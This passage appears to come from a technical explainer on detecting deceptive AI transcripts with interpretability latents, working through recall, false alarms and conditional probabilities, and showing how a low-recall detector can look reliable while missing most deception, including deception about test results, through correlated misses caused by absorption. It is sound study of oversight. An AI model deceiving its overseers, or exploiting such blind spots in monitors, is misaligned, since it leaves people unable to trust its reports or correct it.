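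| Recall | Deceptive transcripts missed | Honest transcripts with no alarm | Chance of deception if silent | Chance of deception if it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 891 | 3.3% | 89% |
| 20% | 80 | 891 | 8.2% | 69% |

With 20% recall, the latent's failure to fire barely lowers the original 10% probability. When it does fire, it is still right more than two thirds of the time, so someone who checks only those cases would find it fairly reliable and might never learn that it misses four out of five of the cases it should detect.

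If a second latent has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and their errors are independent, the chance of deception when neither fires is still 6.8%. If both latents miss the same kinds of deception, the chance stays closer to 8.2%.

These rates have to refer to whole transcripts. Suppose instead that a latent fires on 20% of deceptive tokens and a transcript contains ten of them. If the misses were independent, the latent would fire at least once in 89% of such transcripts. But absorption makes the misses correlated. If a narrower latent fires in place of the general one whenever the deception is about test results, the general latent can miss all ten tokens, along with those in every other transcript of the same kind.
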